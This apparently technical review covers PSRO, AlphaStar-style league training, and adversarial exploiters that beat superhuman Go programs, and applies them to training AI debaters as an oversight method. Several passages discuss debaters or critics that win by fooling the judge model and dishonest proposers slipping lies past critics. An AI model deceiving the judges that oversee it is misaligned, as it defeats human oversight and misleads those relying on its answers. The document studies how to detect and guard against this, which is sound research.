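If every best response is exact, PSRO with equilibrium weights reaches an equilibrium of any finite two-player zero-sum game, at worst after adding every strategy. But a trained policy is only an approximate best response. If each player's trained response scores within δ of the best possible, and neither improves on the current mixture, exploitability is at most δ. Nobody knows δ for a language-model debater. Training might miss a strong line of attack, and PSRO would then stop at a mixture that a better-trained critic could beat.

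The best response also need not belong to the equilibrium. In *Pipeline PSRO*, McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020) prove a weaker property for symmetric games. If the population lacks some of an equilibrium's strategies, at least one of the missing strategies does not lose to the current mixture. If honest argument were the equilibrium of debate, it would not lose to any population. But PSRO adds whatever scores highest, which could be a trick that works only against the debaters already in the population. The trick would then need a rebuttal, and each such exchange would take another round.

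Stopping early is also risky. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three strategies. The second beats the first by 1, the third beats the second by 2, and all other pairings are draws. If both players start with the first strategy, exploitability is 1. Double oracle then adds the second and puts all the weight on it, which raises exploitability to 2. Exploitability falls to zero only in the next round, when double oracle finds the third strategy. In a nine-strategy version, exploitability rises in every round except the last. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) notes that exploitability can rise by any amount before convergence, and that large games have too many strategies for PSRO to list them all.

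This happens because the restricted game leaves out opponents not yet in the population. *Anytime PSRO* instead looks for the mixture of existing policies that does best against an unrestricted opponent. In the example, that mixture is two thirds the first strategy and one third the second, with an exploitability of 2/3. In the exact version, exploitability can never rise, because a larger population only adds options. The reinforcement-learning version trains one opponent and adjusts the mixture's weights as that opponent learns. It has no formal guarantee, but its exploitability rarely rose in the experiments. This version seems the safer choice for debaters, because their developers would almost certainly stop training long before convergence.

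### How many rounds it may take

Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that double oracle can take exponentially many rounds in two broad classes of sequential game. Their results depend on how the algorithm breaks ties. For example, in a game where two players each name a whole number of up to six digits and the higher number wins, every positive number is an equally good reply to 0. The algorithm would finish at once if its oracle returned 999,999, but it would take almost a million rounds if the oracle always returned the next number up. Each extra digit would multiply that number of rounds by ten.

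When several best responses are tied, training with a KL penalty may favour one that slows convergence, because the penalty favours small changes to the policy. If a judge preferred whichever answer was longer, a debater might learn in each round to write only slightly more than its last opponent.

Better weights cannot remove the problem if they depend only on the payoff table. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any rule that turns the table into weights, there is a game of any chosen size in which PSRO, even with exact best responses, either never reaches equilibrium or first has to add every strategy. In some of these games the equilibrium is a single strategy, and a solver with the right information about the full game would need at most three rounds. That information is not available in practice, so the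 paper's method approximates it. The method trains several candidate policies against different mixtures, estimates how exploitable the population would be with each one added, and keeps the one with the lowest estimate. In a 13-card bidding game, the resulting population had an estimated exploitability of 0.046, compared with 0.193 for ordinary equilibrium weights after the same number of game steps.

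Sequential games are hard partly because they have so many complete strategies. Twenty two-way decisions allow more than a million. Some versions of double oracle therefore add actions at individual decision points instead of whole policies. *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a leading version can need a number of samples exponential in the number of restricted games, because it halves its permitted error with each new restricted game. The paper's adaptive version needs only polynomially many. But these methods keep a separate record for each decision point, and in debate every possible transcript is a different decision point.

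These are worst cases, and PSRO has done well in some very large games. *Pipeline PSRO* won 71 per cent of its games against four existing programs for Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree of about 10⁵⁰ positions. McAleer, Fox and colleagues suggest that many moves in a large game are weak and the population never needs to include them. That may be true of debate too, but nobody has measured how many kinds of argument a debater would need.

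### What K rounds cost

Suppose PSRO runs for K rounds with separate proposers and critics. Each round trains one new policy per role, so there are K full training runs per role, or 2K in all. Each population then has K + 1 members, including the one it started with, so the payoff table has (K + 1)² entries. If each entry is the average of M debates, the total is

cost = 2K × (one training run) + (K + 1)² × M × (one judged debate)

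M cannot be very small, because the measured win rate between two evenly matched debaters has a standard error of 5 percentage points after 100 debates and 1.6 after 1,000. The *Anytime PSRO* experiments used 1,000 to 3,000 games per entry for ordinary PSRO, and did not count them as training experience.

For example, with K = 20, M = 1,000 and 100,000 debates per training run, training takes 4 million debates and the table takes another 441,000. Each training debate also takes more compute, because the model updates its weights. But the table grows with the square of K, and with these numbers, after about 200 rounds it would need more debates than training. Humans couldn't judge most of the debates in either total, so PSRO would depend on a judge model.

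In return, every round tests how exploitable the current mixture is, because the new policy trains specifically to beat it. A developer using self-play would need a separate training run to get the same test.

### Ways to reduce the cost

The simplest way to save compute is to train one policy for both roles and tell it at the start which role it has. This halves the number of training runs, and McAleer, Fox and colleagues found it more efficient in practice. *Anytime PSRO* doesn't need the payoff table, because it sets the weights from games that the training opponent plays anyway.

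Other methods train several policies at once. Lanctot and colleagues' parallel version fixes the number of rounds in advance and trains the policies for all rounds together, each against the latest copies of those below it. When a lower policy changes, all the policies above it have to adjust, and McAleer, Fox and colleagues found that this version rarely converged even in small random games unless they gradually reduced the learning rate. Their own pipeline version of PSRO trains the lowest unfinished policy against only finished opponents and freezes it when it stops improving. Meanwhile, the policies above it get a head start by training against opponents that are still changing. The pipeline keeps the guarantee of double oracle, but parallel training mainly saves time, and the developer still pays for every worker.

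Some shortcuts lose the guarantee. Balduzzi and colleagues' Rectified PSRO trains each policy only against opponents it already beats or ties with. McAleer, Fox and colleagues add a fourth strategy to rock–paper–scissors that beats each of the others by 2/5. Once the population contains rock, paper and scissors, rock trains against rock and scissors, and its best response is rock again. The same happens with paper and scissors, so the method never finds the fourth strategy. Ordinary double oracle finds it in the next round. For the same reason, a debater that practised only against opponents it could already beat might miss a better way of arguing.

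Another saving comes from storing the whole population in one network. An extra input, such as an index or the mixture to respond to, selects which policy the network plays, so the policies can share skills instead of learning them again. Zhang and colleagues compared an existing method of this kind, NeuPL, with separate networks. In the 13-card game, NeuPL ended with lower exploitability under all four solvers they tried, although some of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. A language model could take the index as part of its prompt. However, training a new policy may also change the old ones, and the payoff table would then no longer describe the population.

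### Code-Space Response Oracles

A more radical saving is to stop training networks. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write each best response as a computer program. The prompt contains the rules of the game and either the source code of the opponents in the current mixture or a description of how they play. The rest of the loop is ordinary PSRO, run for 20 rounds.

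The researchers compared three ways of writing a program. In the first, the model wrote it in a single attempt. In the second, the model could rewrite a losing program up to ten times after seeing its score. The third used AlphaEvolve, a system that keeps many candidate programs, uses a language model to modify them, and favours the versions that score highest.

One test game was rock–paper–scissors with 1,000 throws per match, against 43 hand-written programs from past competitions. The other was 100 hands of Leduc poker against three opponents: one that always calls, one that folds whenever it can, and one that plays close to the equilibrium of a single hand. In the table, the average is the mean score per match, and the worst loss is the loss to the test opponent that did best.

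| Method | Rock–paper–scissors: average | Worst loss | Poker: average | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, single attempt | 130.2 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| Program, rewritten | 159.8 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| Program, AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| Language model choosing every throw | 193.2 | 67.2 | – | – |
| Near-equilibrium poker strategy | – | – | 39.8 | 0.0 |

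The programs easily beat neural PSRO, but that baseline was weak. It lost to the rock–paper–scissors programs by an average of more than 100 throws per match, when throwing at random would have broken even. A language model that predicts the opponent's next throw is a better comparison. It won more on average than the programs did, but its worst loss was larger, and it needed 1,000 calls per match, while a finished program needs none.

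Information about the opponents was essential. Without it, programs the model wrote in a single attempt still scored 135.3 on average, but the worst loss rose to 614.2. The programs are also readable. The best one for rock–paper–scissors combines 32 methods of predicting the opponent and gives much more weight to those that have recently been right.

A program's worst loss against the test opponents does not measure its exploitability, because none of those opponents had trained against the programs. The poker figures are especially weak evidence because the worst loss always came against the near-equilibrium player, which does not search for weaknesses. Hennes and colleagues also acknowledge that Gemini's training data probably included material on rock–paper–scissors strategies, and that material may have included the competition programs.

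A program for one of these games chooses among a few moves using a short, structured record. A debater has to read an unfamiliar question, understand the opponent's argument and write a reply, and nobody knows how to write that as ordinary code. The program would have to call a language model, and the policy would consist mostly of that model and its instructions. Hennes and colleagues describe earlier work that used PSRO to choose instructions for models in negotiation and debate games. Searching for a best response this way covers only what instructions can elicit from a fixed model, so it could miss a weakness that training would find. Hennes and colleagues also leave open whether their own method can handle games with much more to observe, such as Stratego.

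Debate is also harder to score than poker. Playing thousands of poker hands takes little compute, and the rules determine who won. Each debate needs many calls to a large model, and the payoff table records the judge's decisions, including any mistakes. If the language model or training run finds an argument that reliably fools the judge, that argument is a true best response under these payoffs, and PSRO will add it to the population.

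## AlphaStar's league

PSRO finishes training one policy before training the next against it, whereas league training trains many agents at once, in different roles, against both current agents and stored copies. The fullest example is AlphaStar, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Three quarters of its training agents were trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

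### Why strategies beat each other in cycles

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, each chosen from about 10²⁶ possibilities. Players see only what is near their own units, so they often have to commit to an army before they know what the opponent is building.

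No army is good against everything. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), compares three Protoss units to rock, paper and scissors. Void Rays beat Immortals because they fly and Immortals can shoot only at the ground. Immortals beat Stalkers, and Stalkers beat Void Rays, which they can shoot. An agent in self-play can cycle through these armies, losing its skill at playing both with and against each one it leaves. Training also tends to concentrate on the strategies that are easiest to improve. The neglected ones then look weaker than they are, so the agent tends to practise them even less.

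Cycles, in which one agent beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first, were common in the finished league. Vinyals and colleagues counted the cycles in which each agent beat the next at least 70 per cent of the time. About 3 million included at least one specialist in finding weaknesses, while only about 200 consisted entirely of the all-round agents that the league was meant to produce.

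### Three roles

Every agent in the league starts as a copy of a network trained to imitate human players. As the agents learn, the league stores frozen copies of them to use as opponents.

| Role and number of agents | Opponents | When the league stores a copy | When the agent resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (3) | Current main agents (35%), all stored copies (50%), stored main agents it can no longer beat and stored main exploiters (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
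| Main exploiter (3) | Current main agents, with older copies of them as easier practice | When it beats all three main agents over 70% of the time, or after 4 billion steps | After every stored copy |
| League exploiter (6) | All stored copies | When it beats every one of them over 70% of the time, or after 2 billion steps | After a stored copy, with 25% probability |

A reset returns the agent to the imitation network, so it has to look for a weakness again. It may then find a different attack, whereas with continued training it would probably refine the one it already had. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), who later tried to rebuild AlphaStar in *TStarBot-X*, calculated that a main exploiter had about a day between resets and a league exploiter about two days on average.

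Exploiters do not have to be good players overall. DeepMind compares them to a friend who practises one strategy to expose another player's flaws. A main exploiter has to beat the current main agents, even if an older agent would beat it easily. League exploiters look for strategies that no stored agent can counter.

A main exploiter continually tests how exploitable the main agents are. Once a copy of it joins the league, the main agents keep facing the attack it found.

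A freshly reset exploiter may lose nearly every game to a main agent that has trained for weeks, and learn little as a result. When its win rate is below 20 per cent, it therefore plays half its games against older copies of the main agents, chosen to be near its own level.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

Fictitious play would draw stored opponents with equal probability. After a few weeks, most of those games would be against agents that the learner almost always beats. AlphaStar instead uses *prioritised fictitious self-play*, which picks stored opponent B with probability

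P(B) = f(w_B) / Σ_C f(w_C)

where w_B is the learner's current win rate against B, and the sum runs over all the candidates. The default weighting is f_hard(w) = (1 − w)^p, where a larger p concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. The alternative is f_var(w) = w(1 − w), which favours evenly matched opponents. Main exploiters use it for their easier practice, and so do main agents that are struggling.

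For a learner with three stored opponents, the probabilities are as follows.

| Learner's win rate against the opponent | Equal weights | f_hard, p = 1 | f_hard, p = 2 | f_var |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33.3% | 4.0% | 0.3% | 10.6% |
| 60% | 33.3% | 32.0% | 19.9% | 53.6% |
| 20% | 33.3% | 64.0% | 79.8% | 35.8% |

The weighting matters most when a rare opponent exploits a serious weakness. Suppose a proposer beats 99 stored critics 90 per cent of the time and always loses to the hundredth. With equal weights, it meets that critic in only 1 per cent of its games, so those losses barely lower its average win rate. Under f_hard, that share of games rises to 9 per cent with p = 1 and to half with p = 2. Vinyals and colleagues describe the effect as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result instead of the average.

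Models can also learn less from very hard opponents. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) compared four ways of choosing opponents for language models that competed on mathematics problems. Concentrating on the hardest opponents gave the lowest accuracy, 86.1 per cent, and moving gradually towards harder ones gave the highest, 87.8 per cent. The differences are small and the runs were short, so the result only hints that f_hard may need to be supplemented with something like f_var.

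### The part played by human data

StarCraft has too many possible actions for agents to discover good strategies by trying things at random. An agent skilled with ground units will do worse at first if it builds flying units, because it does not yet know how to use them. Reinforcement learning therefore discourages it from building them.

AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded games between fairly strong human players. The imitation network alone ranked above 84 per cent of human players. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty discouraged each agent from diverging from that network. In some games, the main agents also received a bonus for following a build order (the sequence of early buildings and units) from a human game.

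Vinyals and colleagues tested these parts in smaller experiments, with one race, one map and 10 billion training steps. They report Elo ratings, which turn results against a set of test agents into a single number. On their scale, a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 73 per cent, compared with 91 per cent in chess.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
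| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with human build orders as well | 1,540 |

Starting from the imitation network and then training without a KL penalty gained only 84 points over imitation alone. Adding the penalty gained another 380, so keeping agents close to human play throughout training mattered a great deal. Debaters start with a comparable advantage, because a pretrained language model has already been trained on many human arguments.

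### A high rating can hide forgetting

A direct comparison of self-play and fictitious play used the same small setting, with only main agents. The last column shows the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
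| Past versions weighted by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play's rating was only 21 points below the mixture's, which implies that it would win 49 per cent of games between them. The rating did not show that, at a typical point in training, at least one earlier version of the self-play agent was beating it more often than not. Fictitious self-play retained its old counters but learned slowly. Its rating after the same number of steps implies that it would win only about 28 per cent of games against the self-play agent. Since debaters will also train with limited compute, a mixture of current and past opponents looks like a better default than either alone.

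Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The total gain of 284 points corresponds to a 67 per cent win rate. Vinyals and colleagues also compared whole leagues, with each playing the equilibrium mixture of its agents. The same additions raised the league's score from 6 to 35 and then to 62 per cent.

The test may have somewhat favoured leagues that included exploiters. The test agents included 20 league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, and an agent that has trained against exploiters is likely to be better prepared for them. The larger leagues also had more agents to train, so part of the gain may have come from extra compute. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that exploiters help than of how many points they add.

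### Compute and results against humans

The full league had 12 agents, each trained for 44 days on 32 third-generation TPUs, Google's AI processors. The league therefore used 384 TPUs, which have eight cores each, or 3,072 cores in total. Han and colleagues put the number of CPU cores running the games at 50,400. By the end, the league had stored almost 900 players. Nine of the 12 agents were exploiters, so three quarters of the TPUs trained agents that nobody intended to use afterwards.

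Copies of AlphaStar were easy to store because each needs only 55 million weights to play. At two bytes per weight, 900 copies take up about 99 gigabytes, less than one copy of a language model with 70 billion weights.

The researchers then entered the three main agents anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. The final versions won 61 of 90 games against opponents the service chose, winning 25 of 30 as Protoss and 18 of 30 each as Terran and Zerg. All three reached Grandmaster, the highest league, and placed above 99.8 per cent of ranked players on the European server.

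This is strong evidence of skill but weak evidence of low exploitability. As Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, anonymous matches do not measure how the agent fares against an opponent who can study it over repeated games. Some opponents still beat it with unusual tactics. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites published games in which Grandmaster players easily defeated AlphaStar with a cannon rush, an early attack that builds defensive cannons beside the opponent's base. DeepMind had tested the main agents against 17 set strategies, including a cannon rush, played by agents they had never trained against. The main agents improved against this group as a whole, but that did not show they could stop a skilled human's cannon rush.

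Agents that play Pokémon well can still be very easy to exploit. *VGC-Bench* (2025) trained an agent that won at least one match against a player who had qualified for the world championships. It also trained an exploiter against the strongest agent in each of four settings, and after 3 million steps all four exploiters won about 100 per cent of their games.

### OpenAI Five, a league without exploiters

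At about the same time, OpenAI was training agents for Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the system, OpenAI Five. It played 80 per cent of its games against its current version and 20 per cent against older ones, with no exploiters. Training took 770 petaflop/s-days over ten months, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. A second agent, trained from scratch after the design had settled, took 150 petaflop/s-days and won over 98 per cent of its games against the first.

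OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. It then played anyone online for four days, which tested exploitability better than AlphaStar's anonymous matches because teams knew they were facing it and could try again. It won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games. The 42 losses came against 29 teams, so at least one team beat it more than once. The wins include 3,140 games that humans abandoned, and without those games the win rate is about 99.0 per cent.

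So exploiters are not always necessary for training a strong agent that is hard to beat. It is unclear why the Dota 2 agent did not need them. The game may have fewer damaging cycles, at least in OpenAI's version, which allowed only 17 of the 117 characters. Training also randomised the characters and the items they bought, which may have supplied some of the variety that exploiters gave AlphaStar. Berner and colleagues did not train a version with exploiters for comparison, and four days of human attempts could miss weaknesses that an opponent trained to beat the agent would find.

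Mixing in past versions as opponents remains common and takes less compute than a league. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents drew opponents from their own past versions 75 per cent of the time and otherwise from a fixed pool of 20 policies.

### What later StarCraft work changed

Han and colleagues tried to copy AlphaStar's league with 144 graphics processors, which could process training data at only about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. The attempt failed, with the main agent settling within days on one of two early attacks. Training exploiters for as many steps as AlphaStar's would have taken over ten days per reset, but with fewer steps they could hardly catch up with the main agent.

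In early trials, exploiters that always continued from the strongest predecessor filled the league with similar strong attacks and disrupted the main agent's learning. The solution was to let an exploiter continue from an earlier one that still won 20 to 50 per cent of its games against the main agent, and to reset only if there was none. Some exploiters also started from networks that specialised in particular human strategies. After 57 days, the resulting agent won 35 of 36 games against Master and Grandmaster players, although it played only one race and its training included hand-written rules.

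*SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes StarCraft Commander, a system that uses a different remedy. Its new exploiters branch off from the current main agent, so they do not have to relearn the game, and they earn an extra reward for following a chosen strategy. Trained on one race with about a tenth of AlphaStar's compute, the system beat two professional players 2–0 each. Unlike AlphaStar, it had no strict limit on how fast it could act.

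The performance of AlphaStar's main exploiters fell as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. Huang and colleagues saw the same decline in their own smaller reconstruction, but concluded that the exploiters had become too weak to find the remaining flaws. They assigned some exploiters to the strategies that worked best for the main agent, and others to strategies it had barely explored. These exploiters remained competitive with the main agent.

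After ten days of training with equal compute, the researchers tested both main agents against every stored agent from both leagues. The reconstructed AlphaStar won 70 per cent of games on average, and the new agent won 84 per cent. Against the opponent each found hardest, AlphaStar won 1 per cent of games and the new agent won 44 per cent. The new agent had also learned to scout and to predict what its opponent was building, so the exploiters do not explain all of the improvement. Still, the 1 per cent result shows that AlphaStar's training method could leave a weakness that let one opponent beat it almost every time, and that its own exploiters no longer found. The fully trained new agent later played 20 games against each of three professionals and won 32 of the 60, but its win rate fell as they got to know it.

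### What a debate league would copy

The simplest debate league would have a main proposer, a main critic and one exploiter, and would store copies of all three. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) used a similarly reduced league with a main agent and exploiters that target it. The main proposer would play some debates against the current main critic and the rest against stored critics, favoring those that often beat it. The exploiter would be a critic trained only against the current proposer. When the exploiter won often enough or reached a time limit, the league would store a copy of it and reset the exploiter to the language model from before debate training.

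A second exploiter could be a proposer that tries to get false answers past the current critic. It would keep critics in practice at catching lies, a skill that Irving and colleagues expected them to lose. Stored dishonest proposers would help too, but only with lies that had already appeared in the league.

Resetting the exploiter to the starting model suits debate if that model can already criticise well enough to win sometimes. If it cannot, the exploiter will look harmless for the reason that Huang and colleagues identified, and its failure will be weak evidence about the proposer. Starting the exploiter from the current critic would save compute, as branching did in StarCraft Commander, but it might then miss the same flaws as that critic. It seems sensible to use both kinds of start and to check that the exploiter can find a flaw the researchers have planted.

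AlphaStar's 70 per cent threshold would need adjusting for debate, because it assumes that evenly matched players each win about half their games, whereas the rules of a debate may favour the critic or the proposer. A better trigger would be a clear gain over critics' usual win rate. The league would also have to record win rates separately for different kinds of question, since a critic that wins every debate about statistics and loses most others would have an unremarkable average win rate.

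The harder problem, as in PSRO, is a critic that wins by fooling the judge. If it always wins this way, f_hard gives it the largest possible weight, and the proposer spends much of its training on an opponent that no honest argument can beat. Under f_var, this critic gets zero weight, but so does a critic that always wins because the proposer is always wrong. Both critics have the same win rate, so someone would have to check the debates to tell them apart before storing either one.

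## A superhuman Go program beaten by a trained opponent

Self-play has produced Go programs far stronger than any human, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an exploiter that beat one of the strongest of them in almost every game, even though the exploiter itself loses to amateurs. This suggests that self-play alone does not make a program hard to exploit, even in Go, where one would expect it to. Both players see the whole board in Go, so it lacks the hidden information that is one reason why StarCraft strategies beat each other in cycles.

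Wang and colleagues targeted KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead before each move. Search is measured in *visits*, each roughly one position examined. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that with more than 128 visits per move it plays better than any human.

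### Training against a frozen program

The researchers froze KataGo and trained a much smaller network, the exploiter, to beat it. They kept most of KataGo's training method but made two changes. The exploiter learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. It also used KataGo's network during search to predict KataGo's replies, which requires running the network on any position but not access to its weights. The exploiter could only make legal moves.

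The exploiter started from random weights, so like AlphaStar's reset exploiters it needed easier opponents at first. It began against an early version of KataGo that played without search. Once it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version. After reaching the latest version, it played against that version with increasing amounts of search, up to 131,072 visits.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first exploiter won by inducing KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and was trained with 0.13 per cent as much compute as KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the exploiter lost all 1,000 test games.

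Repeating the training against KataGo with this rule produced an exploiter that uses a different method. It places a small group of stones, lures KataGo into building a ring around them, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. An amateur could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it first.

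The second exploiter also beats KataGo without the passing rule. It used 600 visits per move in these games.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

If the players draw colours at random, the game is symmetric and its value is zero. With a win scoring 1 and a loss −1, an opponent that wins 97.3 per cent of games averages about 0.95 per game, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1.

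More search reduces the weakness but doesn't remove it. Searching ten million visits takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from which it had gone on to lose with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

### Why average strength did not help

KataGo beats professionals, the exploiter beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the exploiter. This cycle includes a player far above the human level, although some researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer in real games as players get stronger, which would make self-play safer at high levels of skill.

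Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the exploiter won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack by studying the exploiter's games, and then won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The same player also beat the bot after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would normally decide the game in the bot's favour. Other people have since used the attack against several more programs.

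Go players had used KataGo as a sparring partner and analysis tool since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had found either weakness. A few months of computing aimed at beating the program tested it better than years of use by skilled people.

One counterexample is enough to show that a program's average strength does not limit how badly it can do in the worst case. It does not show that every strong self-play agent is this exploitable, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

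Because Go is a game of perfect information, it has an equilibrium that requires no randomising, but training may not visit the positions needed to find it. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work by the research institute FAR.AI, suggests that rings of this kind are rare in self-play, so the network gets too little practice at judging them. That would explain why a program that is superhuman in the positions strong players reach can fail badly in positions an amateur can handle.

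### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original exploiter won none of its 50 games against a new version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter further against that version, and it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

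Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two of their own. One was nine rounds of *iterated adversarial training*. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest exploiter and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped rising. The exploiter then trained against the improved KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the way convolutional networks process local patterns.

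Newly trained exploiters beat all three defended programs. The table's last column gives each exploiter's total training compute, including that of the network it started from, as a share of the defended program's.

| Defended program | Exploiter | Program's visits | Exploiter's win rate | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
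| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round exploiter | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The developer added examples of the gift attack and of the newer ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, but by May another ring attack worked.

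The large figure for the vision transformer is misleading because that program trained for only 563 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), and most of the exploiter's compute had gone into the original attack on KataGo. The result still shows that convolutional networks are not the sole cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since playing only against an equal that chooses moves the same way may discourage exploration. They suggest that PSRO might help but did not try it. They also cite another group's hybrid of the two network types, which was more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable.

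The nine-round experiment is the closest of the three to league training, because an exploiter keeps attacking a main agent. The final KataGo beat all the exploiters from earlier rounds, so a developer who tested it only against those would have thought the defence had worked. The final version had also lost some ordinary strength, and the original KataGo won 66 per cent of games against it at 4,096 visits.

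The experiment lacked the variety that AlphaStar's resets were meant to provide. Each exploiter continued training from the previous one, and all nine used some version of the ring attack. The separately trained exploiter started from an early network that had not yet learned the attack, but it found another version. The versions look similar to a human, but KataGo had to learn to defend against each one almost from scratch. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to stop them.

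### A trained opponent as a measuring tool

Nobody can compute a perfect best response for Go, so a trained exploiter serves as an *approximate best response*. The exploiter plays a legal strategy, so its average win rate cannot exceed that of the perfect best response. Its measured win rate is therefore a lower bound on what a perfect opponent could achieve, apart from sampling error.

Poker researchers had already used a version that takes less computation and involves no training. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced this method, called *local best response*. It calculates how likely the opponent is to hold each possible hand, given the opponent's known strategy and bets so far, then picks the action with the highest expected winnings under the simplifying assumption that nobody will bet again.

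Even this crude opponent won more than 3,000 units per hand from each of four competition programs, where a unit is a thousandth of the larger forced bet. A program that folded every hand would have lost only 750 units per hand. In that year's competition, the top three programs had finished less than 24 units per hand apart. *DeepStack* (2017), a paper on a later poker program, likewise describes strategies that tied head to head but differed vastly in exploitability.

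Lisý and Bowling's results also show that a failed attack is weak evidence that a program is hard to beat. One of their test programs used only a few bet sizes. Local best response lost 536 units per hand to it when limited to the same sizes, although a full best response with those sizes would win 90. With 56 betting options, and no betting of its own in the first two rounds, local best response won 2,403 units per hand from the same program.

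In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) replaced the poker-specific assumptions with a trained network and a tree search, so the method would work in other games. They first checked it on games small enough to solve exactly, where it usually won at least 95 per cent of what a perfect opponent would. Like planting a flaw for an exploiter to find, this check tests whether the method can find weaknesses already known to exist. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a set of tools for testing poker programs, also includes a trained best response.

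The researchers then tested two versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program, at Go. The stronger version won about 77 per cent of their direct games but lost 40 per cent of games to its exploiter, while the weaker version lost 20 per cent to its own. This suggests the stronger version was more exploitable, but both figures are lower bounds, and the search for an exploiter may have gone better in one case than the other. When the researchers trained exploiters against gradually increasing amounts of search, the exploiters' win rate rose to around 90 per cent. Wang and colleagues put it at 90 per cent against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent against its full search, and on either figure the first attempts had badly understated the weakness.

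### Plotting the gain against the training budget

A win rate doesn't measure how hard the exploiter was to find. Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against two simple poker strategies whose exploitability, computed exactly, was almost the same (1.01 and 1). The exploiter learned quickly against a strategy that always folds, and took longer against one produced by a few steps of an equilibrium-finding algorithm. The final scores were similar, so the difference was visible only in the training curves.

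Researchers can draw such a curve by saving copies of the exploiter at intervals, testing each against the same frozen program, and plotting win rate against training compute. Three points on the curve for KataGo with the passing rule and 4,096 visits are as follows.

| Exploiter's training (GPU-days) | Share of KataGo's training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
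| 2,223 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

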